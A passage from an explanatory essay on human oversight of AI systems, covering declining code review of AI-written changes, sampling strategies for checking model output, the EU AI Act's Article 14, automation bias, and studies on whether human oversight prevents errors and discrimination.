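People reviewed more than before, despite these percentages. The number of pull requests roughly tripled. The number that received a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose to about nine times the earlier level. Reviewers also handled the extra load by approving more changes without comment.

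As human reviews declined, the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. It should have risen if human review had been preventing many serious errors. Perhaps the automatic reviewers caught the errors, or human review had never caught many. The damage may also take longer to appear, as with a security hole or code that nobody understands well enough to change. He et al. see no sign of a sudden drop in quality but say they can't rule out hidden harms.

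Open-source AI projects show a similar but weaker trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use, but this gap vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the group with the most automation, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% before AI agents were in use.

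A company that can't review everything has to choose what to check, and He and colleagues advise deciding in advance which changes may go through without a person. Suppose the travel agency from the earlier example sends 1,000 visa answers a week and can check 100. In 100 of the answers, a mistake would cost 5,000 euros because the traveller would miss a long-distance flight; in the other 900, it would cost 50 euros. As before, one answer in ten is wrong and staff correct 60% of the errors they look at. Checking the 100 answers where mistakes cost most saves an average of 30,000 euros a week, compared with about 3,270 for checking 100 at random.

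If the agency only checks answers where a mistake would be expensive, though, it won't notice when the model starts to fail on the others, or when someone has wrongly grouped an expensive one with them. It could keep 20 of its 100 checks for a random sample and still save at least 24,000 euros. The agency can also use random samples to estimate how reliable the whole system is. If staff check 300 random answers and find no errors, the agency can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its answers are wrong. That assumes staff catch every error. If they catch only 60%, the limit rises to about 1.7%.

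Sampling can therefore keep human assessment affordable, however much a model writes. But it does not protect a customer who receives a wrong answer outside the sample, so the most harmful errors need separate checks, as the formula for the cost of checking implied.

### Oversight on paper

Requiring human checks by law is much easier than making them work. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess asylum claims, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must normally confirm a match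 before anyone acts on it.

Most of the chatbot answers in the experiments on lay users would fall outside these rules, because asking about a film or a puzzle isn't a high-risk use. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had also delayed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Knowing about automation bias may not help much, since neither the warning to Skitka's students nor the doctors' course on AI eliminated it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier object that the Act focuses on providers, although the bias also depends on the workplace. A provider can display a clear warning, but it can't give more time to a caseworker who has only two minutes per file.

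Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people can't do what most of them require. Such rules can do harm by making a faulty tool look safe, which lets an agency adopt it without fixing it. They also shift the blame. Suppose a benefits office buys software that wrongly flags families for fraud, and a clerk approves 200 flags a day. When a newspaper exposes the errors, the office can point out that a person made every decision, and the clerk takes the blame instead of the managers who bought the software and set her quota.

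One reply is that a human decision-maker does more than catch errors. A family can ask the clerk for reasons, show her a missing document and appeal against her decision. This justifies keeping a person involved only if she has the time and authority to change the result. Green would also keep people involved, but he proposes that agencies first justify using the algorithm, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. Human assessment would then shift from individual cases to the agency's decision to buy the software.

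Later tests support part of his case. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Changing the AI did more to reduce discrimination, although the participants' own biases still affected their choices.

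But poor oversight doesn't prove that the machine would do better alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in an American court, in which a judge deciding on bail saw a risk score for some defendants but not others. The score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The researchers also estimated that the risk score or a language model, deciding alone, would have been less accurate than the judge.
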